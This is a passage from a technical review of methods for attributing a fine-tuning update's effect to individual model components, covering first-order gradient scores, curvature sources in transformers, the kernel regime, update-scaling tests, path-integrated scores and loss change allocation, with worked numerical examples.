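We can also compute the gradient in the fine-tuned model and multiply it by the same weight change. This score, ∇_c R(θ + Δθ) · Δθ_c, estimates how much the metric would fall if we restored only component c of the fine-tuned model to its old weights. The base-end score, which Sun and colleagues use, estimates the effect of patching the fine-tuned c into the base model.

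In the product example, the slopes at the fine-tuned weights (2, 3) are 3 and 2, so the scores for the larger update are 3 and 4. These sum to 7, while the base-end scores sum to 3 and the actual change is 5. Both sums are off because the base-end scores omit the interaction between the weights and the fine-tuned-end scores count it twice. Each fine-tuned-end score is again exact for restoring its own weight alone, since restoring w₁ lowers R from 6 to 3 and restoring w₂ lowers it from 6 to 2.

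If the logits were linear in the weights, the actual change in a log-probability would lie between the two sums. Log-probability is a concave function of the logits, so it never rises above its tangent. The sum using gradients at the base weights could therefore only overestimate the change, and the sum using gradients at the fine-tuned weights could only underestimate it. Real logits are not linear in the weights, so the actual change may fall outside this range, but a wide gap between the two sums is a clear sign of curvature.

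Taking the gradient at the fine-tuned weights works poorly when the metric is the training loss. Once training has converged, small changes to the weights no longer lower the loss, so its gradient is close to zero. Every component then scores close to zero, including those responsible for the improvement. If the old weights are near this minimum, restoring them raises the loss by about ½ ΔθᵀHΔθ, a second-order term that first-order scores omit (H is the Hessian of the loss).

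Wei and colleagues note that the training gradient is often nonzero at a network's final weights. When it is, scores computed with the gradient at the fine-tuned weights depend on whatever gradient remained when training stopped, and rescaling them to match the total change won't make them more informative. A metric other than the training loss may still have a useful gradient there.

Expected reward is sometimes easier to study at the fine-tuned end. The model that solves a problem once in a million attempts before RL solves it half the time afterwards, so samples from the fine-tuned model contain plenty of solutions. If the log-probability of a solution rises linearly along the update, by 13.1 in total, the scores at the fine-tuned end sum to 0.5 × 13.1, or about 6.6. The actual rise is 0.5, thirteen times smaller, so the scores are useless as amounts, but they do reflect the new behaviour.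 Scoring at the fine-tuned end works only if training has not already brought the gradient of the expected reward close to zero.

### Where curvature arises in a transformer

The chain rule divides the Hessian into curvature at the model's output and curvature inside the network. If z is the vector of logits and J is the matrix of their slopes with respect to the weights,

H = Jᵀ H_z J + Σ_k (∂R/∂z_k) H_k

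where H_z contains the second derivatives of R with respect to the logits, and H_k is the Hessian of logit k with respect to the weights. For a log-probability, the term with H_z comes from the output softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities. It makes any two components that affect the same logits interact, as in the saturation example. For a logit difference H_z is zero, which leaves only the curvature inside the network.

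Attention is one source of this internal curvature. *What Does It Mean to Be a Transformer?* (Ormaniec, Dangel and Singh, 2024) derives the Hessian of a single attention layer, which uses a softmax to turn query-key products into attention weights. Without the softmax, the layer's output is a product of the query, key and value matrices, so it has interactions between different matrices but no curvature within any of them. The softmax adds curvature within the query and key matrices, but not within the value matrix, because the output is linear in the value matrix when the attention pattern is fixed.

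The same analysis shows that the query and key curvature vanishes when a token attends to only one other token, but the slope vanishes too, so the first-order scores can still be wrong there. For a head that splits its attention between two tokens, the attention on one of them is σ(s), where s is now the difference between their attention scores. If the update moves s from −6 to 6, the attention on that token rises by 0.995, but the slopes at both ends predict a rise of only 0.03. Because the two predictions agree, comparing them would miss the error. Attribution patching has known failures at attention softmaxes for the same reason.

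*Closing the Curvature Gap* (Petrov, Kiselev and colleagues, 2025) extends the derivation to a whole transformer block. It reports that in an MLP with simple rectifying units, the output has no curvature in the input weights alone or in the output weights alone, except at the units' kinks. But the two sets of weights multiply each other, so they interact. If we treat a whole neuron as one component, this interaction becomes curvature within that component.

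A SwiGLU neuron multiplies three factors, one each from its gate, up and down weights. If each factor grows by 10%, their product grows by 33.1%, close to the first-order estimate of 30%. If each factor doubles, the product grows by 700%, but the first-order estimate is only 300%. A second-order expansion would give 600%, because it still omits the product of all three changes.

Normalisation adds curvature because it divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Petrov and colleagues study a version that divides by the standard deviation, and find that its curvature increases as the standard deviation shrinks. Their formulas require the standard deviation to be above zero. A simpler example is a stream with two entries, a and 1, rescaled to length 1, so that its first entry becomes a/√(a² + 1). Raising a from 0 to 3 increases this entry by 0.95, while the slope at a = 0 predicts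 an increase of 3. Normalisation also makes components interact, since a larger output from one shrinks the relative size of the others' outputs.

It is less clear which of these sources causes most of the error in practice. In an untrained one-block version of GPT-2, Ormaniec and colleagues found that Hessian entries for the query matrix were about a hundred times smaller than those for the value matrix. Petrov and colleagues trained a one-block image classifier on handwritten digits, and the value matrix still had the largest curvature afterwards. Since the attention output is linear in the value matrix, that curvature must come from later operations, such as normalisation or the loss. These models are tiny, and the error also depends on how far fine-tuning moved each matrix, so we can't infer from these results which components' scores to distrust in a large language model.

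### What a small remainder means

When the remainder is large, the scores are not shares of the change. If the scores sum to 5.28 but the metric rose by 2.11, a score of 1 doesn't mean that the component produced 1 unit of the rise. The scores may still rank the components correctly, or predict the effect of patching each one alone.

The scores can be read as a division of the change only if the remainder is small, but a small remainder isn't enough, because errors in individual scores can cancel. Suppose R = log σ(s) − log σ(t) + u, and three components control s, t and u respectively. Fine-tuning raises both s and t from −2 to 4, and raises u by 3. The scores are 5.28, −5.28 and 3, which sum to the actual change of 3, so the remainder is zero. But the components' actual effects are 2.11, −2.11 and 3, so the third component has the largest effect even though its score is the smallest in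 absolute size.

The interaction between parts of an update can also offset the curvature within them. Ruscio and colleagues measured both in individual training steps, splitting each step into a momentum part and a current-gradient part. In one step of a Pythia model with 410 million weights, the loss on the old task rose by 0.139. Curvature along the momentum part added 0.082 to the remainder, curvature along the current-gradient part added 0.013, and their interaction subtracted 0.054, for a net contribution of 0.041. This example divides an optimiser step rather than a network, but the same algebra applies to any division of an update.

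The first-order estimate can have the wrong sign. Ruscio and colleagues found that, for one step of an OLMo model, the estimate was a fall in loss of 0.130, but the loss rose by 0.288. Such reversals seem to be rare for single steps. In a uniform sample of steps from Pythia and SmolLM2 models, 19 passed the numerical checks and raised the old task's loss by more than 0.05. The first-order term accounted for most of the rise in 17 of them, and none was a reversal. This is only weak evidence that component scores are reliable, because a complete fine-tuning update combines many such steps.

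In research on attributing predictions to input features, the requirement that scores sum to the total change is called completeness. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, treat it as one of several axioms that a method may satisfy. Completeness alone barely constrains individual scores, because we could satisfy it by adding the whole remainder to any component. Sarpong and Commey argue that when two methods disagree, it usually makes no sense to ask which is correct, because each method rests on different assumptions about how to divide the change.

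Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for moderately rich classes of models, any method that is complete and linear can fail to beat random guessing about how a model behaves. A method is complete if its scores add up to the total being attributed, and linear if the scores for the sum of two functions are the sums of their separate scores. The theorem doesn't transfer directly to first-order weight scores, because it concerns input features and because weight scores are linear in the metric but not usually complete. It does show that scores can add up correctly and still fail to predict the results of experiments.

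Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining a concrete task. Evaluating the model many times can then work better than a complex attribution method. For fine-tuning updates, one such check is to patch random groups of fine-tuned components into the base model and compare each group's actual effect with the sum of its scores. Errors that cancel over the whole model are unlikely to cancel in every group. In the three-component example, patching only the components that control s and u raises the metric by 5.11, while their scores sum to 8.28. The same comparison is worth making on individual inputs, since a positive remainder on one input can cancel a negative remainder on another.

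## How large an update can be before the approximation fails

No single update size marks the limit. The remainder is at most ½ M ‖Δθ‖², where M is the greatest curvature on the line between the two models, while the sum of the scores grows only in proportion to ‖Δθ‖. If g is the metric's slope at the base model per unit of distance in the update's direction, the scores sum to g‖Δθ‖, and

|remainder| / |sum of scores| ≤ M ‖Δθ‖ / (2|g|)

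To guarantee an error below 10% of the predicted change, the update must be shorter than 0.2 |g| / M. With g = 4 and M = 10, the limit is 0.08. For a second metric with the same M but g = 0.4, the limit is 0.008. The same update can therefore be small enough for one metric and ten times too large for another. Since nobody can compute M for a language model, we have to rely on measurements.

### One training step

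A single optimiser step is the easiest case to approximate, and the estimates of Wang and colleagues tracked the actual one-step changes almost perfectly. They also derive a local error bound, which explains why the approximation usually holds for steps this small. Fine-tuning keeps steps small by using a low learning rate, and most developers also clip the gradient, shrinking it whenever its length exceeds a fixed cap. With clipping, a plain gradient step can be no longer than the learning rate times the cap. There are exceptions, such as an OLMo step for which Ruscio and colleagues found the estimate had the wrong sign.

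The first-order approximation can be accurate for every training step but inaccurate for the whole run, because the slope changes as the weights move. Suppose R = w², and training moves w from 1 to 2 in 100 equal steps. The first step raises R by 0.0201, and the slope at w = 1 predicts 0.02, an error of half a percent. If we recompute the slope before each step, the 100 estimates sum to 2.99, close to the actual rise of 3. But a first-order score uses only the slope at w = 1, so it predicts a rise of 2 and misses a third of the change.

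### Longer training

Wei and colleagues measured how quickly the first-order approximation fails in training data attribution. They took a finished model, trained it further with and without one example, and recorded the difference in loss on test inputs. They averaged over 100 random seeds to remove the noise from the random order of the training data. They compared these differences with first-order estimates computed from the product of gradients at the finished model's weights.

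At NeurIPS 2025, Wei and colleagues reported that first-order estimates were good initially but decayed with further training. Their experiments covered small networks on four tabular datasets, an image classifier, and BERT, an early language model, fine-tuned to recognise sentiment. The estimates decayed faster on some datasets than on others. They suggest that a model whose training stopped further from a minimum moves further when training resumes, which makes the old gradient less relevant. Influence functions, which also use second derivatives, decayed less over longer training but never matched the best first-order results.

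Agreement was much lower for the image classifier and BERT than for the tabular models. Part of the mismatch was noise, because averaging over more seeds raised agreement, mostly over the first 10 or 20. The comparison used cosine similarity, which, like correlation, doesn't measure errors in overall scale.

These results don't directly measure how fast component scores lose accuracy. The first-order estimates in this experiment assume both that leaving out an example shifts the weights in proportion to its gradient and that the loss responds linearly to the shift. Component attribution uses the actual weight change, so it needs only the second assumption. The experiment doesn't separate the errors the two assumptions cause. It does show that a first-order estimate can fail even when the difference in weights is small, because the runs with and without one example may end close together after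 both have moved away from the weights where the gradient was computed.

### What a 1% error is 1% of

Some published errors for longer training look small. Zhang, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*, estimate how a model would perform after training on different subsets of its tasks. To avoid retraining the model each time, they replace its output f with a first-order expansion in the weights. The expansion's average error was 1.02% for an image classifier, 2.40% for a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic, and 0.43% for an RL system controlling simulated robots.

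These percentages are relative to the whole output after training, but attribution needs the error relative to the change in the output. If an output rises from 10 to 10.5 and the expansion is off by 0.105, the error is 1% of the output but 21% of the change. With logits, the percentage is also partly arbitrary, because adding 100 to every logit leaves the probabilities the same but would cut this error from 1% to about 0.1%. Component scores can therefore be excellent or poor when the error is 1% of the output.

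The same paper reports an error of 0.51% for Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, but this is for a change to the examples in the prompt. The weights stay fixed, and the expansion is in the prompt's embeddings (the vectors that represent its tokens). Errors between 0.0007 and 0.018 for models with 7 to 34 billion weights come from the same two prompt datasets and probably use the same expansion, so they are not evidence that fine-tuning a 34-billion-weight model is nearly linear.

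Zhang and colleagues also trained a two-layer transformer on an arithmetic task and tracked the trace of the loss's Hessian, which is the sum of its curvatures over all weights. Under ordinary stochastic gradient descent, the trace kept rising, and a linear model that predicted performance from the choice of training data became almost useless. Under two training methods that favour flat regions of the loss, the trace stayed lower and the linear model kept working. The experiment tested linearity in the choice of data, so it is only indirect evidence about weight updates, but it suggests that how a model was trained affects how large an update can be before the approximation fails.

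### The kernel regime

Under some conditions a network's outputs stay nearly linear in its weights throughout training. Researchers call this the kernel regime, or "lazy" training. In this regime, for every input x,

f(x; θ + Δθ) ≈ f(x; θ) + ∇f(x; θ) · Δθ

where f is an output such as a logit. The name comes from the neural tangent kernel, which measures how strongly training on one input affects the output for another:

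k(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

A small gradient step on x′ changes the output for x in proportion to the kernel k(x, x′). If the outputs are linear in the weights, their gradients don't change during training, so the kernel doesn't either.

A toy network shows how this can happen. Let

f = (a₁b₁ + … + aₙbₙ) / √n

where every weight starts at 1 or −1. Suppose training follows the gradient, and the first-order estimate of the rise in f is exactly 1. Then each weight moves by 1/(2√n), and the estimate is wrong by f₀/(4n), where f₀ is the starting output. With n = 100, each weight moves by 0.05 and the error is 0.0025 f₀. With n = 10,000, each weight moves by 0.005 and the error is a hundred times smaller. The length of the whole update is 0.71 in both cases. The wider network is closer to linear because it spreads the same update over more weights, so each product aᵢbᵢ changes less.

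The linear estimate fails if training puts the whole change into one pair of weights. With n = 100, raising f by 1 through a single pair that starts at (1, 1) requires their product to go from 1 to 11, so each weight must grow to about 3.32. The gradient at the starting weights gives an estimated rise of only 0.46. Fine-tuning that builds a strong new feature in a few neurons may be closer to this case than to the lazy one, and those neurons are the ones an investigator would hope to find.

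*Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to a 2018 proof by Jacot and colleagues that the kernel stays constant in the limit of infinite width. Later work suggested that finite networks can also train lazily. In 2023, Malladi and colleagues proved that fine-tuning a language model can show kernel behaviour under certain conditions, including a meaningful prompt that describes the task. In some of their experiments, fine-tuning did not show this behaviour.

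### Holding fine-tuning near its starting point

Rather than assume that fine-tuning is lazy, Rahimi Afzal and colleagues try to make it so. They add a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² to the training loss, where θ₀ is the pretrained weights and λ sets the penalty's strength. For squared loss and idealised gradient descent, they prove that after training time t

‖θ_t − θ₀‖ ≤ 2 L E (1 − e^(−λt)) / λ

Here L limits how fast the outputs can change with the weights, and E is the size of the model's errors before fine-tuning. With the penalty, this bound never exceeds 2LE/λ. As λ goes to zero, the bound becomes 2LEt, which grows for as long as training continues. The theorem then no longer rules out a large change in the weights, though it doesn't prove that ordinary fine-tuning produces one.

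A second theorem bounds the gap between the outputs of the fine-tuned model and a linearised model. This bound keeps growing with training time t even when the penalty is strong, so it guarantees near-linear behaviour only for a limited time.

The experiments fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a model with 125 million weights, using low-rank adapters. These are some of the results for SST-2, a dataset of film reviews labelled positive or negative:

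| Penalty λ | Distance moved by the weights | Gap to the linearised model's outputs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.292 | 1.712 | 89.3% |
| 10 | 0.336 | 2.303 | 91.2% |
| 1 | 0.520 | 3.217 | 92.8% |
| 0.1 | 1.589 | 3.397 | 92.4% |
| 0 | 2.519 | 2.791 | 91.6% |

The penalty reliably kept the weights closer to their starting point, but its effect on linearity was weaker and less regular. Without the penalty, the weights moved about 60% further than at λ = 0.1, yet the gap was smaller (2.791 versus 3.397). On CoLA, where the model judges whether sentences are grammatical, the gap fell from 1.47 without a penalty to 1.06 at λ = 50, but accuracy also fell, from 79.7% to 74.6%. Moderate penalties reduced accuracy only slightly on both datasets, so a developer who wants an update that is easier to attribute could reasonably try one.

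The gap in these experiments mixes the error of the linear approximation with the difference between two training runs, because the linearised model is trained separately and ends at its own weights. To find the remainder of a first-order score, which is the error that matters for attribution, we have to insert the actual fine-tuning update into the linear formula.

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues stress that their analysis covers only fine-tuning with a penalty, which an investigator who receives a finished pair of models usually can't add. For ordinary fine-tuning, the investigator needs to check whether linearity holds.

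### Linear outputs with a curved metric

A loss or log-probability can be nonlinear in the weights even if the logits are perfectly linear, because the kernel regime removes curvature inside the network but not the curvature of the final softmax. In the earlier saturation example, the first-order estimate was exact for the logit difference but two and a half times too large for the log-probability. First-order scores for the loss can therefore be badly wrong even when a paper has correctly shown that fine-tuning is in the kernel regime.

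Zhang and colleagues avoid this error by linearising only the outputs. They estimate the new logits from the gradients, then compute the loss from those logits with the usual formula. The same idea shows which kind of curvature is causing a large remainder:

1. Add 1% of the update to the base model in 32-bit precision, measure the change in each logit, and multiply it by 100. This approximates the linear prediction for the full update.
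2. Add the predicted changes to the base model's logits and compute the metric from the result.
3. Compare this value with the metric in the fine-tuned model.

If the two agree but the first-order scores don't sum to the actual change, most of the error comes from the metric's nonlinear dependence on the logits, so switching to a logit difference should help. If they disagree, the logits themselves depend nonlinearly on the weights, and changing the metric won't fix this.

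The method also works for one component at a time by scaling only that component's update in the first step. This requires an extra run for each component, about as much compute as patching in its real weights, so it is mainly useful for diagnosing an error.

### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

RL leaves more of the stored weights unchanged than supervised fine-tuning does, and it moves the weights in different directions. Zhu and colleagues report that supervised updates concentrate on each matrix's principal directions, along which it amplifies its input most, while RL updates mostly avoid those directions and barely change the amplification.

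A shorter update has a smaller bound on its remainder, which favours first-order scores for RL. But the bound also depends on curvature and the metric's slope, and none of these comparisons measures either. Avoiding a matrix's principal directions doesn't guarantee that the approximation is accurate, because a direction that the matrix hardly amplifies can still strongly affect a particular metric once the update has changed it.

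Unlike the penalty in the RoBERTa experiments, the drift penalty in RL usually restrains changes in the model's output probabilities. The weights can therefore still change a lot in directions that hardly affect the outputs on the training prompts but may affect them more on other prompts.

A linear estimate of an answer's probability can also fail when the answer is long, because small changes at each token add up. Suppose an update raises the log-probability of every token in a 500-token solution by 0.01. The log-probability of the whole solution rises by 5, making the solution about 148 times as likely. If its probability was 0.1% before the update, it is about 15% afterwards. A linear estimate of the probability predicts a rise of only half a percentage point, even if the log-probability is exactly linear in the weights.

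### Straight paths and small changes

During RL the weights move almost linearly. Straight-line fits to their movement over training have reached an average R² of 0.914 (1 would be a perfect fit). This doesn't guarantee that a first-order approximation will work well for such a run.

The approximation can fail even when the weights move in a straight line, because its accuracy depends on how the metric changes with the weights. Suppose a weight w moves from 0 to 1 at constant speed, and the probability of success is σ(20w − 10), where σ is the logistic function. The probability rises from nearly 0% to nearly 100%, with most of the increase, from 12% to 88%, between w = 0.4 and w = 0.6. Extrapolating from the slope at w = 0 gives a total rise of less than a tenth of a percentage point.

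First-order scores depend only on the weights before and after fine-tuning, not on the path between them. But if the weights moved in a nearly straight line, the checkpoints saved during training lie close to that line, so measuring the metric at those checkpoints shows roughly how it changes along the line.

Even a small relative change in the weights can make the approximation fail. Suppose a neuron adds up 4,096 inputs, each equal to 1 or −1, using weights of size 0.02 with unrelated signs. The sum typically has a size of about 1.3. If every weight then changes by 0.0004, or 2% of its size, and the signs of the changes are random, the sum shifts by about 0.03. If every change instead has the same sign as its input, the shifts add up and the sum moves by 1.6, more than its original size. Because training changes weights in directions that affect the loss, a fine-tuning update is likely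 to be much closer to the second case than random noise of the same length would be.

For the same reason, a model's stability under random noise is weak evidence about the effect of an update. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues moved RoBERTa's adapter weights in random directions, as far as fine-tuning had moved them, and measured how sharply the outputs responded to differences between inputs. The largest response rose by less than 2%. This suggests that the model is robust to noise, but the experiment did not test the direction of the fine-tuning update or the curvature along it.

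### Scaling the update

The most direct test is to apply only part of the update and see whether the metric R changes as the gradient predicts. This means measuring R on the same inputs with the weights set to θ + αΔθ, for α = 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. If the first-order scores sum to S, the predicted change at each scale is αS, and the measured changes can be plotted against this straight line. Once the gradient is known, the test needs no further backward passes.

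Suppose that S = 3 and the results are:

| Scale α | Predicted change | Measured change | Shortfall as a share of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 3% |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.25 | 17% |
| 1 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 33% |

The shortfall grows roughly in proportion to α, as expected when second-order terms cause most of the error. If we set the acceptable error at 10% in advance, the approximation holds up to about α = 0.3, where the metric has made about 40% of its eventual gain. Multiplying the scores by 0.3 then gives a reasonable estimate for that smaller update. If the scaled-down model already shows the behaviour of interest, attributing the smaller update may be enough. Otherwise, we need gradients from points further along the line between the original and fine-tuned weights.

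A curve that stays flat and then climbs steeply suggests a threshold, which the starting gradient doesn't capture. A curve that leaves the line at α = 0.5 but returns to it at α = 1 has zero remainder only because errors along the way happened to cancel. Detecting either shape requires extra runs at intermediate points. If the measured change is already far from the line at α = 0.1, repeating the test at α = 0.01 is the first step, to rule out a coding error.

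The scaled weights should stay in 32-bit precision, because rounding can erase a small weight change when it is scaled to a tenth of its size, making the metric appear flatter than it is. The test is especially easy with low-rank adapters, because multiplying the adapter's fixed scaling factor by α scales the whole update. For a model trained by RL, the log-probability of fixed responses is a safer metric than average reward, because sampling noise in the reward can hide the small changes at α = 0.1.

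It also helps to draw separate curves for at least a few dozen inputs, because upward and downward bends can cancel in the average.

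## Following the path from the old weights to the new

When the metric's slope changes over the course of an update, we can compute the gradient at many points between the base and fine-tuned weights and multiply the average by the weight change. The resulting path-integrated scores sum to the actual change in the metric, however large the update is.

### Why the scores sum to the actual change

Let α run from 0 to 1, so that the weights θ + αΔθ move in a straight line from the base model to the fine-tuned one. By the chain rule, the metric changes along this line at the rate

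d/dα R(θ + αΔθ) = ∇R(θ + αΔθ) · Δθ

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrating this rate from 0 to 1 gives the total change in R. Sorting the dot product by component then gives

R(θ + Δθ) − R(θ) = Σ_c [∫₀¹ ∇_c R(θ + αΔθ) dα] · Δθ_c

The integral in brackets is component c's average gradient along the line. The first-order score has the same form but uses the gradient at the base model instead of the average. Integrated gradients is the same path calculation applied to a model's inputs or activations rather than its weights.

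In the earlier saturation example, the two components' first-order scores were 3.52 and 1.76, but the log-probability rose by only 2.11. Their path-integrated scores are 1.41 and 0.70, which keep the 2:1 ratio and sum to the actual rise.

Averaging the gradient along the line also works for metrics whose gradient is zero at the base model, such as divergence from the base model. The gradient is generally nonzero further along the line, so the path-integrated scores sum to the full divergence. For example, if R = w₁w₂ and both weights move from 0 to 1, each weight scores 0.5 instead of 0. Accuracy is still unusable because its gradient is zero almost everywhere on the line.

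### Computing the average

1. Choose a number of points, K, and place them at α = (k − ½)/K for k = 1, …, K. Each point is then the middle of one of K equal segments.
2. At each point, load the weights θ + αΔθ in 32-bit precision, run the model on the inputs, and compute the gradient of R.
3. Multiply each gradient entry by the full change in that weight, add up the products for each component, and add the results to a running total.
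4. Divide the totals by K.
5. Compare the sum of the scores with the actual change in R. Then double K and repeat until both the sum and the individual scores settle.

The last step has to include the individual scores because their numerical errors can cancel when the scores are added. Following the path takes K backward passes instead of one. The neuron analysis that took Sun and colleagues 28 seconds with one gradient would take about 23 minutes with 50 gradients, still far less than the 20 days needed for weight patching.

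For a smooth metric, a few points are often enough. In the saturation example, one point gives a total of 1.61, two give 2.095, and ten give 2.107, against an actual change of 2.109. A single gradient at the midpoint takes no more computation than a first-order score and is exact whenever R is quadratic along the line. Placement also matters, since a rule that includes one endpoint of the line but not the other would be off by 1.2% here even with 100 points, about twenty times the error of ten midpoints.

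An accurate estimate takes more points when the path crosses a sharp threshold. In the earlier example, where the probability of success is σ(20w − 10) and w moves from 0 to 1, the probability rises by almost exactly 1. The estimate is 5 with one midpoint, 1.68 with three, and 0.998 with ten.

Expected reward is harder, because its gradient at each point requires fresh samples from the model with those weights. If the log-probability of a solution rises linearly along the line, the model whose success rate goes from one in a million to 50% gains half of its increase in reward in the last 5% of the line. In that case, it is better to concentrate the points near the fine-tuned end and weight each gradient by the length of the segment it represents.

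### The total is fixed but its division is not

The theorem doesn't require a straight line. If γ(α) is any smooth path from the old weights to the new, component c's score is

∫₀¹ ∇_c R(γ(α)) · γ_c′(α) dα

where γ_c′ is the rate at which that component's weights move. The scores have the same sum on every path, but each component's score can differ. For R = w₁w₂, moving from (1, 1) to (2, 3) raises R by 5:

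| Path | Score of w₁ | Score of w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 3 |
| w₁ moves first, then w₂ | 1 | 4 |
| w₂ moves first, then w₁ | 3 | 2 |
| w₂ rises to 11, w₁ moves, w₂ falls back to 3 | 11 | −6 |

When w₁ moves first, w₂ is still 1, so the move adds only 1 to R. Then w₂ rises by 2 while w₁ is already 2, which adds 4. In the reverse order, w₁ moves after w₂ has risen, so its move adds more to R. In the last row, w₂ mostly rises while w₁ is small and falls while w₁ is large, so its score is negative even though it ends higher than it started.

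These differences come entirely from interaction between the weights. With two weights, each weight's score differs between two paths by the integral of the mixed second derivative, ∂²R/∂w₁∂w₂, over the area between the paths. Here that derivative is 1, and the two paths that move one weight at a time enclose a rectangle of area 2, so w₁'s score differs by 2 between them. If R were a sum of functions of one component each, every path would give the same scores, even if some of those functions saturated.

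Averaging the two orders gives 2 and 3, the same as the straight line, but the two methods don't always agree. For R = w₁²w₂, with both weights moving from 0 to 1, averaging the orders gives each weight half of the change in R, while the straight line gives w₁ two thirds.

Scores that add up to the correct total can also be worse at predicting experiments. In the first example, the straight-line scores of 2 and 3 match neither the effects of patching each weight alone into the old model (1 and 2) nor those of restoring each weight's old value alone in the new model (3 and 4). The scores are shares of the joint change, so an investigator looking for the single patch with the largest effect may do better to use first-order scores or run the patches.

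### Following training step by step

Lan and colleagues chose the path the optimiser took. Their method, loss change allocation (LCA), uses the loss on the whole training set as the metric. It estimates how much each weight contributes to the change in loss at every training step, so a negative score means the weight helped to lower the loss. Adding scores over weights or steps gives the contribution of a layer or of a whole training run.

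In experiments training small image classifiers from scratch, first-order estimates of the change in loss at each step were badly wrong at the learning rates used. For ResNet-20, a network with 273,000 weights, the estimates overstated the total fall in loss by 1,190%. The average error was only about 0.01 per step, but the errors added up over 5,000 steps because the loss tended to curve upwards, which gave most of them the same sign.

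LCA therefore uses Simpson's rule within each step. If g₀, g_½ and g₁ are the gradients at the start, middle and end of a step, the rule replaces g₀ with

(g₀ + 4g_½ + g₁) / 6

Since one step's end is the next step's start, this needs only two gradients per step. Lan and colleagues subdivided any step whose error was above 0.001 and kept the total error for a run below 1%. The method takes a lot of computation because each gradient covers the whole training set. For ResNet-20, the gradients took 18 to 20 seconds per step on one graphics card, or more than a day for the run.

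They found that barely half of the weights helped at any given step. The average was 50.7% for ResNet-20 trained with stochastic gradient descent, and ranged from about 50% to 58% in the other networks. Most weights alternated between helping and hurting, so no fixed group was responsible for the progress. In ResNet-20, the average weight reversed direction every 6.7 steps.

In ResNet-20, the updates to the first and last layers increased the loss over training as a whole, consistently across ten runs. Freezing the last layer at its initial weights improved the final training loss, but freezing the first layer did not, because the other layers then reduced the loss less. So a harmful score on the training path doesn't establish that the model would be better off without that layer's update.

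Lan and colleagues suggest that the last layer hurts because it lags behind the others. With a momentum of 0.9, each update relies on gradients that are on average nine steps old. When they reduced this delay for the last layer alone, its contribution improved almost in proportion to the reduction, while the contributions of the other layers got worse.

They also found that layers tended to make their largest gains at the same steps. In a three-layer digit classifier, all three layers had a peak gain for the same digit at the same step 9.4 times on average, compared with 0.4 times when the layers' curves were randomly shifted by up to two steps.

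### What noisy gradients can explain

In the Alignment Newsletter in 2020, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah offered a simpler explanation for several of these findings. He imagined a version of LCA that measures the loss on the small batch of examples that produced each update, uses only the gradient at the start of the step, and studies plain stochastic gradient descent. As with the single plain gradient step discussed earlier, no weight could then hurt. Positive scores must therefore come from one or more of three sources: the difference between the batch and the full training set, curvature within the step, and momentum or other features of the optimiser.

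Shah guessed that the batch matters most. There are many ways to lower the loss on a few examples, and most of them don't carry over to the rest of the data. For most updates, a weight would then have about an even chance of helping on the full training set, and a small number of updates with a real general effect would raise the overall share that help to slightly above half. He suspected that batches also explain why layers learn at the same moments, since some batches may be easier to learn from or contain more examples of a particular class.

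One result in the original paper supports him. When Lan and colleagues enlarged the batch to 5,000 images, a tenth of the training set, the share of helpful weights in ResNet-20 rose to 56.2%. But almost 44% of the weights still hurt, so batch noise probably isn't the whole explanation. Shah proposed adding the three differences back one at a time to separate their effects, but he did not run the experiment himself.

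Noise and curvature together could make an entire layer's movement raise the loss on average. Where the loss curves upwards, random movements raise it on average even when they have no preferred direction. Lan and colleagues argue that noise can't be the explanation because a batch gradient equals the full gradient in expectation, but this covers only the linear part of the change in loss. The momentum experiment is better evidence that the lag plays a part, though it doesn't rule out a contribution from noise.

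The sign of one weight's score at one step means little. Totals for larger components over many steps are less noisy, and repeating the fine-tuning run with the data in a different order shows which totals are stable.

### Locating forgetting

The metric can be a loss other than the one training reduces. *Localizing Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (Wiewel and Yang, 2019) integrated the loss on an old task while a network trained on a new one, so that each weight's score measures its contribution to forgetting. The paper proposed comparing the sum of the scores with the exact change in the old loss, and adding intermediate points within each step if the two differed too much.

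Wiewel and Yang tested a small image classifier in three settings, with ten runs of each. In the first, the network learned handwritten digits and then types of clothing, with a separate output layer for each. In the second, it relearned the digits after a fixed shuffling of their pixels. In both settings, the total contributions of the dense layers fell towards the output, as the layers got smaller. In the third, the network learned new digit classes with a shared output layer, and the contributions rose towards the output. Wiewel and Yang caution that the results depend on the architecture, the initial weights and the optimiser. The contrast between settings is more informative than the ranking within any one setting, since the architecture and training procedure stayed the same.

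In October 2026, Ruscio and colleagues applied the idea to language models, using their method of splitting each step into a part from gradients stored in the momentum and a part from the current gradient. The models first learned to classify the sentiment of film reviews, then trained for 128 steps on news topics with Adam, a standard optimiser with momentum. The metric was leakage, the negative logarithm of the total probability the model gives to the old task's set of answers.

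In all 13 training runs that they replayed in this detail, the stored gradients pushed leakage up overall and the current gradients pushed it down. These totals use the slope at the start of each step, so they leave a remainder. Three of the runs show how much it can matter (all values are in nats, the unit of natural logarithms):

| Run | Stored gradients | Current gradients | Remainder | Actual change |
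|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, seed 61, different labels for the new task | +11.183 | −2.709 | +2.062 | +10.536 |
| Pythia-410M, seed 51, different labels for the new task | +4.591 | −0.675 | +0.624 | +4.540 |
| Pythia-410M, seed 52, same labels for both tasks | +0.667 | −1.131 | +0.599 | +0.136 |

In the last run, the two contributions sum to −0.464, so the first-order estimate predicts a fall in leakage, but leakage rose. The remainder was positive in all 13 runs, which is the same direction of error that Lan and colleagues found. Even at fine-tuning learning rates, small errors that mostly have the same sign can add up over a hundred or so steps and reverse the sign of the total.

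The harmful contributions came mainly from older gradients of the new task. In the Pythia run with seed 51, gradients 1 to 4 steps old contributed −0.649, those 5 to 16 steps old contributed +3.382, and those more than 16 steps old contributed +1.841. Gradients left over from the old task contributed only +0.017.

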